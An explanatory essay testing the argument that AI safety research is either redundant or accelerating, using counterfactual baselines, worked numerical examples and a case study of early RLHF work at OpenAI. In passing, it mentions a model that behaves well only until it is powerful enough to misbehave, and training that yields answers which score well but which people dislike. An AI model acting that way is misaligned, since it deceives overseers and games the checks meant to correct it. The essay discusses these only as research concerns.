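# Can AI safety research be both redundant and accelerating? Testing the dilemma against a single counterfactual baseline

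## The dilemma and the terms needed to test it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. A large part of it is alignment research, which aims to make an AI system do what the people who build or use it intend. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, such as write longer programs or solve harder mathematical problems. The two overlap, and the overlap has given rise to a charge against safety research that takes the form of a dilemma:

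1. If others would have done the safety work anyway, it is worthless.
2. If others would not have done it, it is harmful, because it advances capabilities.
3. So it is never worth doing.

A commenter put a version of this dilemma to Paul Christiano beneath his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano is a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The two claims also appear separately. *The AI people have been right a lot*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the redundancy claim that companies would probably have studied the inner workings of their models whatever the safety movement did, because customers do not want a black box. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* makes the harm claim that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning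 that they bring powerful AI sooner.

Defenders of safety research have a reply, and it also consists of two conditionals:

1. If others would have done the work anyway, they would have produced its side effect on capabilities too, so the work does no harm by that route.
2. If others would not have done it, its benefit to safety is real as well, and one has to weigh that benefit against the harm.

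Under this reply, a critic who showed that a project adds a little safety and a great deal of capability would still have a sound objection to it. The dilemma's two conditionals are also consistent, since they concern different circumstances. A critic errs when they conclude that a project is harmful by counting its capability gain but setting its safety benefit to zero, because that zero assumed that others would otherwise do the work. Calling a single project both redundant and accelerating makes the same mistake more plainly.

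The reply relies on a calculation familiar from the ethics of career choice. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) imagined a graduate, Sophie, whose work for a charity saves ten lives a week. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if she declined, a slightly less efficient person would take the post and save nine. Sophie therefore saves only one extra life a week. MacAskill applied the same subtraction to a harmful job. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she makes the climate worse only to the extent that her work leads to more carbon dioxide than her replacement's would have, and MacAskill thought it unlikely to lead to any more. Competition for a post therefore reduces blame for harm as well as credit for good. It would be unfair to subtract the nine lives from Sophie's credit but blame her for all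 the emissions, and defenders of safety research have the same complaint about how their work is judged.

### How safety work can speed up AI, and why that might be bad

"Capability" can mean what a system is able to do, or what people can get done with it. Alignment work affects the second almost by definition. A chatbot that learned the right answer in training but responds with abuse is of little use to a business, and training it to stop both improves the product and brings the model closer to what its makers intended. Better products bring in customers and investors, and developers spend the money on researchers and computing power, which they use to build more powerful systems. Christiano accepted that RLHF makes AI systems more useful, but thought its effect on progress was small and indirect, since RLHF does not appear to add the kind of capability that directly affects risk.

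Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, put more weight on the commercial route. He compared practical alignment techniques to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so the control mechanism is part of what makes a bomb worth building.

Other routes are more direct. Tools for understanding a model's internals help developers see what they are building and so build it faster, as *Safety isn’t safety without a social model* points out. An AI system trained to tell the truth can also give true answers to someone who is trying to build a dangerous one. According to *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, safety research and AI development may well share bottlenecks. Current systems are weak at messy conceptual reasoning and unreliable where nobody can check the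 answer, and fixing either weakness would speed up both kinds of work. *My simple model for alignment vs capability* treats alignment research as, in effect, a subset of capabilities research, because capabilities research leads eventually to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability, and alignment research leads to *aligned* AGI. That is probably too simple, since a proof that some training method must fail is alignment research and need not help anyone build anything. But it does explain why classifying projects as alignment or capabilities will not settle how much each one contributes to either goal.

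This would not count against safety research if faster AI progress were welcome. Some people consider it harmful because they expect sufficiently powerful AI to be dangerous by default and see the years before it arrives as the time available to prepare. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues that for anyone who gives unaligned AGI more than a one-in-ten chance of leading to catastrophe, speeding up public progress towards it is "obviously bad". People who oppose acceleration may still want the technology. Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, writes that he spent several years trying to bring AI about as fast as possible, and that he and his co-author would think it a tragedy if humanity never built minds smarter than its own. They object to rushing, which they think forfeits the benefits. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, has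 the different worry that even a perfectly controlled superhuman system would put enormous destructive power within reach of many people, and that institutions need time to adapt. In his view, alignment work that makes such systems commercially viable shortens that time without removing the danger.

Others dispute the premise. Christiano argued that holding AI back now can produce an overhang, a gap between what systems could do and what people realise they can do, which later closes abruptly. He also expected most of the effective safety work to come from people studying systems much closer to the dangerous ones, so that early delay helps less than it seems to. A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* listed two more reasons people give for wanting AGI early: the geopolitical situation may get worse, and AGI may help with the world's other problems, including other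 threats to human survival. The dispute remains open, but testing the dilemma requires granting the premise for the sake of argument, because without it the charge of harm fails under any comparison.

### Terms

Much of the confusion around the dilemma arises because writers use words like "anyway" and "impact" to mean different things. A small example helps to define these terms. Heavy snow has fallen on a steep lane, and at seven in the morning a woman who lives there clears it so that an ambulance can get through.

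The **baseline** for judging a piece of work is what would have happened without it. In the lane example, it is the morning when she stays in bed and everybody else does whatever they would then have done. People who argue about AI often leave their baseline unstated. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* makes this complaint about people who blame safety advocates for starting the race to build AI. These people seem to assume that the field would still have focused on safety without those advocates.

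The **counterfactual effect** of work is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened in the baseline. If the council's plough was due at nine, the woman's counterfactual effect is that the lane was clear two hours earlier, because the plough would have cleared it anyway.

**Strict redundancy** means that without the work, others would have produced the same result at the same time and in the same form. If someone shovels snow from a stretch of road at seven, the work is strictly redundant if a neighbour would otherwise have shovelled the same stretch at seven. **Eventual redundancy** means that others would have produced the result, but later or in a different form, as when a plough would have cleared the snow at nine. The **lead time** is how much earlier the result arrives because of the work, which is two hours in the plough example.

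**Spillover** is the contribution of safety work to making AI systems more capable, useful or profitable. In the lane example, a reckless driver at the top of the hill can also use the surface she cleared for the ambulance. **Acceleration** is how much sooner powerful AI arrives because of spillover, compared with the baseline. If the driver never gets up before half past eight, he sets off then instead of at nine, and the acceleration from her shovelling is thirty minutes.

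So a lead time of two hours can produce an acceleration of half an hour. Likewise, a safety technique that arrives a year early need not bring powerful AI forward by a year, because a shortage of chips or the lack of some other idea may be holding progress back. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant suggested describing a commercial side effect by how many dollars of investment it moved and how far forward in time. The timing matters because the amount alone doesn't show when the investment would otherwise have arrived.

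A **baseline switch** occurs when someone measures the safety benefit against one baseline and the spillover against another in the same argument. It is a kind of equivocation, the fallacy of using one expression in two senses and drawing a conclusion that depends on their being the same. Suppose two neighbouring shops both sell fireworks in the week before New Year. A resident complains that the first shop does its customers no service, since without it they could have bought the same rockets next door, and that it ruins everyone's sleep, since without it the street would have been quiet. The first "without it" assumes that the other shop is still selling fireworks, while the second assumes that nobody is. Either comparison might be worth making, but the resident can't combine them, because the street would not have been quiet if customers had bought their rockets next door. The shopkeeper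 can make the opposite switch by taking credit for the children's delight as though he were the only supplier and dismissing the noise because the shop next door would have caused it anyway.

### What "anyway" leaves out

A yes or no is rarely enough to answer whether others would have done the work anyway, because the question combines at least four others: who would have done it, when, in what form, and what the researcher would have done instead.

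It is easier to feel sure that somebody else would have had an idea than to name a person or company with the skill, money and motive to pursue it. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* warns against assuming that what is obvious to oneself is obvious to everyone, because few researchers work at the cutting edge of machine learning and, before ChatGPT, they faced little market pressure. For ordinary jobs, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire you, but for research ideas there is seldom an employer to ask.

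The comparison also depends on how many people it removes. An **individual baseline** is the world in which one person or organisation does not act and everyone else responds as they would. If one person stays indoors on a lane full of willing shovellers, the snow still gets cleared. A **group baseline** is the world in which a whole set of people or organisations does not act. If all the shovellers stay indoors, the ambulance gets stuck. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* relies on this contrast when it objects that small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher excused their own because others were about to cause it anyway. The objection is stronger against a policy for the whole field than against one researcher's decision, unless that decision influences what the others do.

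Most claims that scientific work is redundant mean that someone else would eventually have done it, so the work's effect depends on the lead time. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* contends that even a short lead can matter a great deal, because progress compounds and a small early push grows into a large one. A commenter replied that compounding adds nothing to the acceleration if capabilities grow exponentially. If capabilities double every year and someone doubles them overnight, every later milestone arrives one year sooner, whether it was three years away or thirty. The acceleration can therefore be estimated as the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. The commenter is right about exponential growth, though another participant noted that a different growth curve could give a different answer.

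Form matters because a substitute can differ from the original in important ways. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* describes a bystander who pushes the paramedics aside and revives an injured person, but damages the patient's spine through lack of training. The patient would have recovered fully in the paramedics' care, so the bystander's counterfactual effect was a spinal injury. Research can do similar harm if a mediocre project discourages someone else from starting a better one.

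The difference can also change the two effects that the dilemma compares by different amounts. Christiano thought that cruder techniques could have fixed many of the obvious faults that RLHF fixed in commercial models. If so, much of the commercial gain would have happened without RLHF, while whatever alignment researchers learned from RLHF in particular might have come later. Other projects could have a ready substitute for their safety benefit but not for their commercial gain. The first half of the reply therefore holds without qualification only for strict redundancy. When the substitute differs in form, one has to ask separately how much safety and how much capability it would have supplied.

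A strictly redundant project has no effect on the world through its results, but it still takes up years that the researcher would have spent on something else. *The AI people have been right a lot* makes this point against effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good: if AI would have developed much the same way regardless, the effort might have achieved more through malaria nets or campaigns for caged hens. This complaint about waste can be entirely fair even if the complaint about acceleration is false.

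The same question applies to the people the researcher displaces. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the simple method of comparing a worker with the replacement, because the replacement leaves another post, which a third person fills, and so on. A full account would add up the changes at every link in this chain. If a safety researcher takes a job and the runner-up starts a second safety project, the hire has done more good than the researcher's own results show. If the runner-up goes to work on capabilities, the hire has done less good and may have caused some acceleration, even though the research itself had no spillover.

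## What follows when both effects are measured against one baseline

The dilemma and the reply both compare the actual world with one in which somebody did not do the work. Writing each comparison as a subtraction makes it easier to notice when an argument swaps one baseline for another. Let S stand for the state of safety, meaning how much people know and have put into practice about keeping AI systems from causing harm, and let K stand for the state of capabilities. Then:

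- safety effect = S(actual) − S(baseline)
- capability effect = K(actual) − K(baseline)

"Baseline" must refer to the same world in both lines. S excludes the harm from faster AI because that harm is already included in K. Nobody can measure S or K precisely, but one can often tell whether each difference is zero or which direction it goes, and the dilemma depends on little else.

### What strict redundancy proves

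Defenders claim that if others would have done the work anyway, its side effect on capabilities does no harm. For strict redundancy, one can prove this:

1. S and K depend on certain features of the world, such as which results exist, when they became available and in what form.
2. If the work is strictly redundant, the actual world and the baseline match in all these features.
3. Since S and K depend on nothing else, S(actual) equals S(baseline) and K(actual) equals K(baseline).
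4. Both effects are therefore zero.

The weak point is step 2. Strict redundancy guarantees the same result in both worlds, but the researcher and any displaced rivals may spend their time differently. So the proof covers only the effects of the result itself, and extending it to the researcher's whole decision requires counting those differences separately.

If the capability effect is not zero, the two worlds differ in some feature that K depends on, so the work was not strictly redundant. A critic therefore contradicts themselves by saying both that a project's results sped up AI and that somebody else would have produced the same results on the same day.

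Defenders would be wrong to conclude that such a project must also have helped safety. Suppose the lane is cleared at seven, when the plough was due at nine. The reckless driver sets off at half past eight because the lane is clear, and nobody calls the ambulance until ten. Measured against the plough's arrival at nine, the early clearing let the driver out thirty minutes early and did nothing for the ambulance. The safety effect can also be negative. If the plough driver sees a clear lane and passes by without spreading grit, the ambulance may skid at ten on ice that he would otherwise have treated.

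So a capability effect shows only that the worlds differ somewhere, not that they differ in safety or that the difference is an improvement. A safety fix that mainly lets a company release a product, for example, could accelerate capabilities without improving safety.

Defenders who claim that the benefit is real whenever others would not have done the work also need to assume that the work would be good for safety if nobody else supplied it. Critics who call the work worthless only because others would do it have already accepted this assumption, since their objection doesn't apply when others would not. Other critics think that the work teaches nobody anything about dangerous systems, whoever does it. They have not accepted the assumption, and they can object to the work without switching baselines.

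### Choosing the comparison world

The baseline is a world that never happened, so nobody can observe it. Philosophers have developed rules for reasoning about such worlds, largely to explain what a cause is. Lewis (1973) wrote in *Causation* that the difference a cause makes must be "a difference from what would have happened without it", which is the same idea as the counterfactual effect.

To decide what would have happened, Lewis compared possible worlds (complete ways things might have gone) by their overall similarity to the actual one. On his account, the sentence "If the paper had not appeared, the product would have been late" is true if some world with no paper and a late product is more like ours than any world with no paper and the product on time.

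Lewis also described how to remove an event from history. Normally, one leaves everything as it was until just before the event, makes a small change that prevents it, and lets history continue from there. For a research project, this means that rival groups keep their grants, skills and half-written drafts, and then do what they would have done without the project.

The rule excludes arguments that change the past to explain why a team missed an idea. For example, a researcher might argue for their team's importance by saying, "If our team had missed this idea, it would have been because the idea was harder to find, so our rivals would have missed it too." Lewis discussed the same mistake with a barometer. If its reading had been higher, he thought, one should normally suppose that the barometer was faulty, not that the weather was different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual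 Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis called the mistaken reasoning "backtracking" and excluded it when judging what depends on what.

These rules do not always pick out a single world. Lewis thought that overall similarity was vague and would stay vague, and he conceded in a footnote that some contexts and wordings favour the backtracking reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a clearer example of how context matters. Suzy, who is allergic to coconut, steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill. The theft made her ill compared with leaving the shop empty-handed, but not compared with paying for the same cake. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer concludes that causal claims have a hidden contrast, meaning that one thing *rather than another* caused this outcome rather than that one.

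"Publishing the method sped up AI" also leaves the alternative unspecified. The author might have kept the method private, published it a year later or worked on something else, and the acceleration may differ in each case. Which comparison to use depends partly on context. Someone deciding whether to publish should compare publishing with secrecy, while a funder may want to compare the project with the next one on the list. Each comparison is legitimate, but whoever picks one for the harm has to use it for the benefit too. Lewis was reluctant to make the truth of causal claims depend on context, and preferred to say that context affects which causes are worth mentioning. A single baseline is required whether or not he was right, because calculating the difference publication made requires a specified alternative, whatever "cause" means.

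A critic can also switch baselines unnoticed by talking about causes. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and smashes it. Suzy caused the breakage, even though Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. In the same sense, a safety team can be a cause of a commercial boom that rivals were about to set off anyway. A critic might blame the team for causing the boom, then deny it credit for its safety work because somebody else was about to do the same work. The critic would then be judging the harm by who caused it but the benefit by how much difference the team made.

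When someone else would have produced the same result later, the work affects only when the result arrives. The encyclopedia reports an example by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett in which December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. We would ordinarily say that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. Likewise, a researcher whose rivals were a year behind has made the result arrive a year earlier.

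### A worked example: twelve months of lead time

The numbers in this example are invented. A team publishes a method for checking whether an AI model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer. Without the team, another group would have published the same method twelve months later. Developers also use the method to find faults in their models, which raises the pace of capabilities progress by 1%.

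During those twelve months, the field makes as much progress as it would otherwise have made in 12.12 months. After that, the method would have been available anyway, so the lead stops growing. Powerful AI therefore arrives about 0.12 months (just under four days) early.

The early method also lets ten people start follow-up safety work a year sooner. If they would otherwise have done no safety work that year, this adds ten person-years of safety research. If they would have done other safety work, the gain is only how much better the new work is.

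Whether the project is worth it depends on how many safety researchers lose those four days. Since 0.12 months is a hundredth of a year, each researcher loses a hundredth of a person-year before powerful AI arrives. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) gives a rough count of 300 alignment researchers. With a field of that size, the acceleration removes three person-years of safety work, and the project still has a net gain of seven. With a field of 1,000, it removes ten, which cancels the gain. The relevant field size is the one just before powerful AI arrives, because that is when the days are lost, and the field may be much larger by then. If Christiano is right that safety work becomes more effective as dangerous systems get closer, losing those days would do even more harm. So a critic can use a single baseline throughout and still conclude that the project is not worth it.

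The baseline switch makes the project look far worse. Suppose that powerful AI is ten years away and the method makes progress 1% faster. Since another group was twelve months behind, the project adds only twelve months of faster progress, which brings powerful AI forward by 0.12 months. The critic's figure is 1.2 months, ten times too large, because it assumes that nobody else would have found the method for ten years. Yet the critic also says that the method's safety value is nil because someone would have found it eventually.

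The critic also makes a mistake on the safety side. "Eventually" does not mean "at the same time", so the ten people still gain a year. A defender can make the opposite switch by claiming ten years of follow-up work while admitting to only four days of acceleration. The table gives the results for a field of 300 researchers.

| How the effects are measured | Safety research gained | Safety research lost to acceleration |
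|---|---|---|
| Others follow after one year, for both effects | 10 person-years | 3 person-years |
| Nobody follows for ten years, for both effects | 100 person-years | 30 person-years |
| Critic's switch | 0 | 30 person-years |
| Defender's switch | 100 person-years | 3 person-years |

In the two consistent rows, the gain is the same multiple of the loss, so a longer lead increases both without changing which is larger. Real effects need not grow in proportion to the lead. For instance, ten years of follow-up work might yield less than ten times as much as one year if the easy discoveries come first.

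### When nobody knows whether others would have done it

Usually one can only guess whether somebody else would have done the work. Let p be the chance that the work is strictly redundant, and suppose that otherwise nobody would have replaced it. Let b be the safety benefit and h the harm from acceleration if nobody would have replaced it, both on the same scale. With chance p both effects are zero, and with chance 1 − p the net effect is b − h. The expected net value, which is the average weighted by these chances, is:

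p × 0 + (1 − p) × (b − h) = (1 − p)(b − h)

Unless p is 1, the factor 1 − p is positive, so it can shrink the net value but not change its sign. A project with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 6 has a net value of +4 if nobody would have replaced it. If there is a 0.9 chance that somebody would have, the expected value falls to +0.4. Raising p further moves the value closer to zero but cannot make the project harmful.

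The result applies equally to defenders of a project who argue that someone else would have built it. Redundancy makes a harmful project less harmful but cannot make it good. If the benefit is 6 and the harm is 10, the net value is −4, and a 0.9 chance of redundancy raises it only to −0.4.

Redundancy still matters when choosing between projects, since a researcher who could do something else worth +2 should not pick a project worth +0.4. The values of b and h must also describe the cases in which nobody else would have done the work, and those cases may be unusual. If nobody else is working on a problem, a solution might be especially valuable, or it might go unused because nobody is there to build on it.

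The result also requires the same chance of redundancy for both effects, and this can fail because a research project is often a bundle whose parts have different replacements. Imagine a team that trains a model to find deliberate sabotage in computer code. The team publishes its finding that the approach works, and it also releases the trained model as a tool. Several university groups were close to the same finding, but none of them had enough computing power to build a tool that companies would want. Suppose that the safety benefit of 10 comes from the finding and the harm of 6 comes from companies using the tool to build AI faster. If others would have supplied the finding with a chance of 0.9 and the tool with a chance of only 0.3, the expected net value is:

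(1 − 0.9) × 10 − (1 − 0.3) × 6 = 1 − 4.2 = −3.2

The team's net effect can change sign without switching baselines. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely versions of what would have happened without the team. In 30, others supply both the finding and the tool, so the team's effect is zero. In 60, others supply only the finding, and the team's net effect is −6. In 10, others supply neither, and the net effect is +4. The average is −3.2, and within each version both effects are measured against the same baseline.

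When the finding is very likely to be redundant, a small difference between the two chances is enough to make the project harmful. With a 0.9 chance that others would supply the finding, its expected benefit is only 1, and the tool's expected harm exceeds this once the chance of a replacement tool drops below about 0.83. If the finding had only a 0.3 chance of being redundant, its expected benefit would be 7, and the project would do more good than harm even if no one else would have built the tool. The argument is therefore most useful to critics when they can show that the safety part of a project was almost certain to appear anyway. Even then, they may have shown only that the team should publish the finding and keep the tool to itself, which would leave an expected value of +1.

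Unequal chances can also give a project that looks harmful a positive expected value. If the benefit is 6, the harm is 10 and the two chances are swapped, the expected value is 4.2 − 1, or +3.2. Headcounts give some reason to expect chances like these. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compared 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning capabilities. Because the capabilities field is so much larger, someone else seems more likely to soon find a commercially useful idea than a safety idea. The headcount is weak evidence about any particular project, though, since most of those 100,000 people were working on other things.

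The type of research matters too. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, expects that someone else will often have the same mainstream idea within a few months or years. He thinks stranger research is less likely to bring powerful AI forward, but would bring it forward by more if it did. Someone who claims that one part of a project was more likely than another to be done by someone else should therefore be able to say which part has a ready replacement, which part does not, and who would have supplied the replacement.

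### Why a month can be worth more to one side than the other

Counting person-years treats one year of work by ten people as equal to ten years of work by one. Soares thinks this is a serious mistake in safety research. He is criticising the common defence that "my research advances capabilities, but it advances alignment more." This defence draws on the idea of differential technological development. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, defines it as slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that increase safety, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

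Soares distinguishes parallel research, which many people can do at once, from serial research, whose steps must follow one another. Hiring more people shortens parallel research but not serial research, because nobody can begin a serial step before understanding the last one. In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. The four can proceed at the same time, but hiring more people won't finish any of them sooner.

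Now suppose that AGI is 26 years away, one year more than the serial work needs. A project that brings AGI forward by two years would leave too little time to finish that work. In the model, this would be fatal even if the project completed all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares suspects that people who offer two units of alignment progress for one unit of capabilities progress are usually making this kind of trade.

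His model changes the conclusion about the invented twelve-month lead. One such project uses up only about four days of the spare year, but a hundred would use up all of it. Those hundred would also supply 1,000 person-years of follow-up research, more than all the parallel work in the model, but one more project that used up four days would still make the serial work late.

The lead matters much more if the method is the next step in the slowest of the four pieces of serial work, because publishing it a year early can then finish that piece a year early. The field gains twelve months on that piece and loses four days. The same lead time could therefore help safety a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which work needed the result. This is why Soares is more favourable to some theoretical research on the nature of goal-directed agents, even though it might advance capabilities. He thinks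 that progress there is more serial than in most current alignment research, and that its practitioners are less likely to publish results that speed up the field.

A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* objected that capabilities research may also have a serial part. If safety researchers contribute only to the parallel part, they may not bring AGI forward by much, because developers would still be waiting for the serial steps. The commenter suspected Soares would reply that building an unaligned AGI needs few or no further serial steps.

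In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) argues in more detail that the serial part is real. He points out that some computations in AI experiments have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let developers run more experiments at once but do not shorten each experiment. Researchers also have to divide up the work without duplicating it and then combine what they find. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

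Trammell writes about what happens after AI systems take over research, and he gives the objection only limited support for earlier periods. He thinks a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up the work. If so, extra help with capabilities has usually made a difference. He also says hardly anyone has studied how large the limit on parallel work is, so nobody currently has a good way to estimate numbers like the 1% in the invented example.

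Participants also disagreed about how serial safety research is. One noted that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering can absorb many more people at once, as the rapid technological progress of wartime suggests. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle, but that many engineers can help build on the framework once somebody works it out. Another participant questioned whether a full theory is necessary. An imperfect craft of alignment might be good enough for the next generation of systems, which could then help researchers improve the craft before anyone built stronger systems.

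The participant who compared theory with engineering had a practical objection. Favouring serial work makes most sense if somebody can tell which work is serial and assign researchers to it correctly. But institutions make mistakes, and people may learn which questions matter only by doing a lot of parallel research first. A year spent observing current models could then save several years of work on a theory of the wrong thing.

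Some serial steps may also have to wait until AI systems become more capable. A commenter gave the example of image-recognition networks, where researchers could make little sense of what small networks had learned from simple pictures but could understand much of what larger networks had learned. If safety research is waiting for better systems to study, building those systems sooner also lets the next safety step start sooner. But it leaves less time for all the later steps, so one would need to know how many there are to judge whether it helps overall.

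Another commenter asked Soares for numbers, arguing that almost everything people do affects when AGI arrives and that other effects may matter more. The commenter cared most about the interval between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of it might be worth between 0.5% and 1% of the value of the future. They thought building systems close to the limit of what is possible could help lengthen the interval, even if it sped up AI today. Another participant asked why such work would not bring the end of the interval forward by as much as the beginning. A third expected developers to build superintelligence before they understood it, which would make the interval negative.

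## Case: early research on learning from human feedback

RLHF began as safety research and later became a standard way of making chatbots useful. It is a good test of the dilemma because Christiano has published both a defence of the work and a guess at how much it sped up AI, and his critics answered him directly.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a number known as a reward, and changes so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody has a formula for how good a summary or an apology is, though, and people can't rate every one of the huge number of attempts that training takes. RLHF therefore uses a limited number of human judgements to train a second model, which then does the rating. With a language model, it works like this:

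1. The language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons.
2. Developers train a reward model, which reads an answer and gives it a score, until its scores match people's choices as closely as possible.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

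Step 2 needs a rule that connects scores with choices. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the usual rule is:

chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, a person has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. People only choose the better of two answers, without rating either, and developers adjust the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible under this rule.

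The reward model is only an estimate of what people would choose. If training pushes too hard towards high scores, the language model starts producing answers that score well but people dislike, so developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from how the model wrote before this training. The penalty doesn't help when the people comparing answers are wrong, for instance when they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Christiano expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble partly because it is hard to judge the consequences of an action. He also worried that a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave.

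### The work at OpenAI

Christiano first wrote about learning from human feedback in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls that before then, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong once it worked. He wanted to get it working so that people would study its failures and build something better. One candidate was iterated amplification, in which a person tackles a hard question with the help of AI assistants, a new model learns from the result, and the cycle repeats.

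He considered using feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. The resulting 2017 paper, written with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, dealt with Atari games and simulated robots instead of language. People compared pairs of short video clips, and one simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

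Applying the method to language took longer. In mid-2017, Christiano and Alec Radford tried it on an older type of language model, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, but later said this schedule was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, wanted to start with RLHF and move on to debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. He started a larger team in 2018, and it completed its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Ryan Lowe eventually led the effort to apply it to OpenAI's products. Christiano left at the start of 2021.

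### What Christiano thinks the work achieved

Christiano argues that RLHF benefited safety mostly through the work it made possible. It is hard to persuade anyone to work on the failures of a method that nobody has tried, especially when existing models misbehave in simpler ways. Researchers also learn which problems deserve attention by building the method. He says much of the earlier alignment work mattered only if RLHF turned out to need an impossibly large amount of human feedback. More ambitious proposals such as debate use the same components as RLHF, and getting them to work takes engineering experience that a field devoted to theory would lack.

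In a footnote he added later, Christiano also estimated the effect on capabilities. He made a "wild" guess that his involvement in RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But this calculation covers only the years to 2020. If RLHF kept attracting investment after that, the total effect would be larger, except to the extent that others would have developed RLHF by then anyway. His small estimate therefore seems to depend on his work eventually becoming redundant, on its later effects being small, or on both.

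Christiano also thinks losing those days did little harm. So few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018 that, in his view, moving a public awakening like the one that followed ChatGPT forward by a week would do little harm. He takes the lost days from the beginning of the period, whereas the invented twelve-month example took them from the end, when the safety field may be large. If the awakening brings both developers and safety researchers into the field, an earlier awakening shortens the quiet period before it and leaves the time between it and powerful AI unchanged. If the safety field grows at its own pace, perhaps because universities take years to train people, the lost days come from the end. In either case, the early safety work also belongs to the quiet period, when few people were around to build on it.

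### Neutral or harmful?

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that if other people would have done RLHF anyway, Christiano's work "must have been net-neutral", and if they would not have, it was net-negative because it advanced capabilities. This argument is more careful than the usual form of the dilemma because it sets both the benefit and the harm to zero when others would have done the same work, as strict redundancy requires. In the other case, however, the commenter mistakenly concludes that the work was harmful overall by counting the harm without the benefit.

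Christiano rejected the claim that the research was neutral because "doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He said the commenter's reasoning would imply that scaling up language models makes no difference to AGI, since others would have scaled them up for other purposes. He thinks most science and engineering has its effect by making things happen sooner.

If Christiano's work was strictly redundant, this reply fails, because the work made nothing happen sooner or differently. But strict redundancy would have required another group to produce the same results in the same years, and he remembers most researchers dismissing the approach before 2017. It is much more plausible that the work was eventually redundant, meaning that others would have produced the results later. In that case the reply succeeds, but the harm also returns, because a head start for researchers who want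 to study RLHF's failures is also a head start for a company that wants a more obedient product. Christiano's comparison with language models shows that he accepts this, since it implies that people who scale up a model early speed up AI even if someone else would have done it later.

Christiano was also told that the work, if not redundant, was net-negative. He answered that a negative effect has to be weighed against the positive ones, since most things have some bad effects, including LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. If the work was strictly redundant, it had no effects to weigh. Otherwise he is right, but his answer doesn't show whether the good effects were larger than the bad.

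The commenter also objected that work like this avoids alignment's core problems and produces attractive graphs instead, which doesn't depend on baselines. Christiano called that view of what is "core" unjustified. But he accepts in the post that if training on human evaluations can't work as an approach to alignment, this would be a powerful argument against RLHF, largely because most of the benefits would not be real. A critic who believes it can't work can leave out the benefit in every baseline without inconsistency.

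Other critics say that RLHF hides problems by removing their symptoms, so nobody looks for a deeper fix. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that developers would otherwise have tried many cruder fixes. The second point is a fair appeal to redundancy, since those fixes would also have hidden the symptoms. But they would also have supplied some of RLHF's benefits.

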